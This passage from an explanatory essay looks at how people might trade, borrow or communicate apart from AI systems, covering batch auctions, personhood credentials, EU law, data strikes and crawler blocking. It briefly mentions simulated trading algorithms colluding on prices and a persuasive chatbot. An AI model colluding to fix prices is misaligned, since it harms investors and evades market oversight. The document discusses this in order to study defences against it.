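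But the slow market might not cope. If it normally handled 2% of trading, it would face up to 50 times its usual orders when traders moved to it. In 2010, firms that went back to trading by hand couldn't keep up with a tenfold increase. The slow market would need to keep spare money and staff that it rarely used.

The economist Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether AI might buy when people panic. If so, switching it off would remove buyers just when they were needed. Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be many AIs acting alike, as many large investors did in the crash of 1987 when they followed portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell. Requirements for capital and collateral, limits on size and borrowing, and a mix of different traders already reduce this kind of risk without a separate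 market, but they do not give people anywhere else to trade.

### Auctions that make speed worthless

Exchanges can also remove some advantages of speed without anyone leaving. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fills them together at one price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that when there are too many orders at that price, each gets a proportional share, so an order gains nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier in the interval.

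Suppose news raises a share's value from $50.00 to $50.10 while a dealer is still offering 1,000 shares at $50.00. In continuous trading, the fastest firm buys them all and makes $100. In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't cancel, several fast firms bid for the same shares and push the price toward $50.10, so the dealer loses little. Dealers who lose less to fast firms can offer everyone a smaller spread.

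*Libra* (2019) gives a formula for a race between two traders, one of whom is *d* milliseconds slower. If each interval lasts *L* milliseconds and *d* is no greater than *L*, the slower trader wins with probability

½ × (*L* − *d*)/*L*

In continuous trading, the slower trader always loses. If trades are instead batched into auctions, a trader who is one millisecond behind wins 25% of races when auctions run every two milliseconds, 33% when they run every three and 49.5% when they run every 100. A person who needs a full second to react would still lose every time, but ordinary investors benefit from the smaller spread without needing to win races.

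The auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that everyone, even people in a hurry, has to wait for the next auction and can't be sure their order will go through. Few people would mind waiting a tenth of a second, but *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that auctions would have to be about an hour apart to make prices much more stable, and that people would then trade elsewhere in between.

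Major exchanges had not adopted the proposal when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) appeared. However, several European exchanges run such auctions alongside continuous trading, and the American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

Batch auctions do little against an AI that can predict tomorrow's share price, because it can still profit by placing its order in any of today's auctions. They might help against collusion, though, since the simulated algorithms described earlier relied on the last price to enforce it. Brunnermeier suggests that frequent auctions, random auction times and less detailed public data would make it harder to tell who had stopped colluding and slower to punish them.

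### Could a market keep AI out?

An AI that doesn't depend on speed could use a slow market as easily as a person could. A ten-second delay would ruin a forecast that was useful for one second, but it would hardly affect one useful for a week. A rule against AI would also be hard to enforce, because a trading firm could open an account in an employee's name and have the employee type in whatever its program recommended. Rajan asks whether the real contest is between people and AI, or between people who use AI on both sides.

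Even a few disguised AI traders could make the slow market unattractive. In the illustration, if they were 5% of arriving traders and the fee was 5 cents, dealers would need a half-spread of about 3.7 cents on top of the fee. Each trade would then cost 8.7 cents, compared with 6.5 cents in the fast market.

The slow market would also have to follow the fast market's prices. If a share rose to $51 in the fast market while someone in the slow market still offered it at $50, anyone watching both could buy at $50 and sell at $51. European batch auctions are designed to follow the main market, setting their prices within its current spread. Following the fast market gives people in the slow market an up-to-date price without any effort in normal times, but in a crash it would bring in the unexplained prices they had tried to avoid.

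An exchange for people only would also need a way to check that its users are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer, such as a government, gives a person only one credential, and websites can't use it to link what that person does on different sites.

A personhood credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is at the keyboard, made the decision or is honest. People could rent theirs to an AI for, say, $20 a month. At that price, a spammer who earns $1 a month from each fake account would have to stop, but an AI that makes $10,000 a month from trading needs only one account and could easily afford it. Personhood credentials can therefore limit the number of fake users but offer little protection against one very capable AI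 trader.

World ID, run by a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, is an existing system of this kind. It scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). According to a press release by Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, the Orbs had verified more than 18 million people by late July, about 0.2% of the world's population, and the network had provided over 475 million proofs since its launch three years earlier.

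Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder are among the companies adding World ID (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). In October, World introduced tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Okta and Vercel, another software company, have worked with World on ways to verify that a person approved an AI's action. Such approval identifies someone who can take responsibility, but it doesn't keep AI out.

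Requiring this credential today would exclude nearly everyone. Axios also mentions analysts' concerns about its security and governance. If banks or employers began requiring one company's iris scan, a system meant to protect people could trap them, because those who refused the scan could lose services they depend on.

### What the law offers captives

A borrower with only one willing lender can't avoid a computer's decision by going elsewhere. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people avoid the program without leaving the institution, by giving them a right not to be subject to decisions that a program makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. When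 a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling matters for people who can't avoid a bureau by refusing to deal with it.

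In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The current text starts with a person's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, while the new text would list the cases in which companies may use them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. The right to human intervention would remain, but more people might have to receive an automated refusal before they could reach a person.

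Human review helps only if the reviewer can disagree with the program. If 1,000 rejected applicants a month ask for a review, five-minute reviews take about 83 hours of staff time and half-hour reviews take 500. Brunnermeier describes the same problem with requiring people to approve large AI trades. People who have to approve too many trades start approving all of them, and people who can't understand a trade have no basis for rejecting it.

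Other laws address different reasons why people stay. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless that is obvious. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date. A notice doesn't reveal how capable the AI is or what its owner wants, and the chatbot that argued about immigration was just as persuasive when people were told it was an AI.

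The Digital Markets Act covers very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Article 7 requires their messaging services to exchange messages with any rival that asks, starting with messages between two people. Group chats follow within two years of designation and calls within four. WhatsApp and Messenger became gatekeeper services in September 2023, so group chats were due by September 2025 and calls are due by September 2027. Article 6 gives users of gatekeeper services free, continuous access to their data so they can take it to a competitor.

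Letting people exchange messages across apps could solve the problem of the parents who all stay on a harmful app. In that example, staying was worth 6 points to the first parent, and moving alone was worth nothing. If the first parent keeps 70% of the value of contact with the other parents, moving alone is worth 7 points, which is a reason to leave.

New York City has preserved a non-digital way to pay by generally requiring shops and restaurants, since November 2020, to accept cash without charging cash customers more. They may refuse bills larger than $20, and the rule doesn't cover online or telephone orders. The rule also helps keep cash available for an emergency like the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

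| Rule | Whom it helps most | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention under the GDPR | People a program has refused a loan or a job | Someone whose reviewer simply repeats the program's answer |
| Notice under the AI Act | People who would leave if they knew they were dealing with an AI | People who know but have no alternative |
| Message exchange under the Digital Markets Act | People who stay on an app because of their contacts | Users who stay on a social network for its public posts |
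| Data portability under the same act | People who would otherwise lose years of stored data | Users whose friends won't move |
| Cash acceptance in New York City | People without a bank account or who don't want a record of every purchase | Anyone buying online |

These rules do little to help a tenant whose local landlords all use the same pricing software, or an investor who has to sell shares to meet a margin call.

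### Withholding data

People who depend on a service may still be able to withhold something it needs. In a data strike, they keep using the service but stop providing the data that improves it, for example by deleting their history and browsing as guests. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated such strikes against a movie recommendation system, using one set of 1 million ratings from 6,040 people and another of 20 million ratings.

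Vincent and colleagues took the movies each person had rated four stars or higher and measured how many of them the system placed near the top of that person's list. In the smaller set, a personalized system found 77.4% of these movies, only 1.4 percentage points more than a list ranked by average rating. Such small improvements can be worth a lot of money, so they calculated how much of this gain a strike would remove.

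| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from personalization lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Gain lost by users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With the larger set, the strike mostly hurt the strikers, who got the same recommendations as any guest. The remaining users' ratings still contained nearly all the information about taste that the system needed. 77% of users would have had to strike for the others to lose as much as they did in the smaller set. In the smaller set, a strike by 37.5% of users made the system no better than a method from 1999.

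Leaving the service does far more damage than a data strike. When 30% of users boycotted the smaller system, the share of well-liked movies that it found fell from 77.4% to 53.9%, because it could no longer recommend anything to the people who had left. When 30% went on a data strike instead, the share fell only to 76.7%. But a strike is easier to join, because people can keep watching movies.

Vincent and colleagues consider a strike by 30% of users realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But those surveys counted people who had taken part in any such campaign, so getting that many users to join one particular strike would be much harder.

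Smaller groups can have an effect if their tastes are unusual. When half of the horror fans went on strike, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the other horror fans as for everyone else. A competing service might win those fans over, but the strikers would mainly be hurting people like themselves.

The simulations assume that the company retrains its system without the strikers' data. If it doesn't, the system keeps what it already learned from that data. *Data Leverage* (2020) therefore argues that a strike's success depends on how well the law can force companies to retrain or delete their models. Large language models learn from far more text than any one group could withdraw, so a small strike would probably affect them even less than it affected the larger movie system.

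### Websites that turn AI crawlers away

Website owners can withhold data by refusing access to crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. Sites use a public file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they don't want. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines these files for the million most visited websites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for young software and finance companies, and IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 publishers. Search Engine Journal describes a study of the top news sites in the United States and Britain.

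| Websites | Share that block crawlers collecting training data |
|---|---|
| 100 top American and British news sites | 79% block at least one |
| About 500 publishers | 38.1% block OpenAI's |
| 1,000 most visited sites, September 2025 | 25.2% block OpenAI's |
| Million most visited sites, September 2025 | 10.6% block OpenAI's |
| 569 startups, October 2026 | 3.2% block at least one |

News sites make money from their articles, while startups use their websites mainly to attract customers, so startups have less reason to withhold their pages. Many sites also distinguish between training an AI and letting it find current pages to answer a question. Only three of the 569 startups blocked a crawler used for AI search. But 71% of the top news sites blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for AI answers, even though this can keep them from appearing as a source.

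A website can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to collect its pages, but crawlers can ignore the request. Studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied, but others may not, and an AI company can also get the text from a third party. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies made earlier. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, came from sites that now refuse the crawler that collected it.

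Withdrawal seems to have helped some publishers bargain. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Publishers have less leverage over Google. They can stop it from training its Gemini models on their pages, but blocking its main crawler would also remove them from its search results.

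Blocking also changes what AI models learn from. Among news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking may not explain the whole decline, and the collection's average educational quality did not fall. But if highly rated outlets keep withdrawing their work, people who get their news from chatbots may get worse answers.
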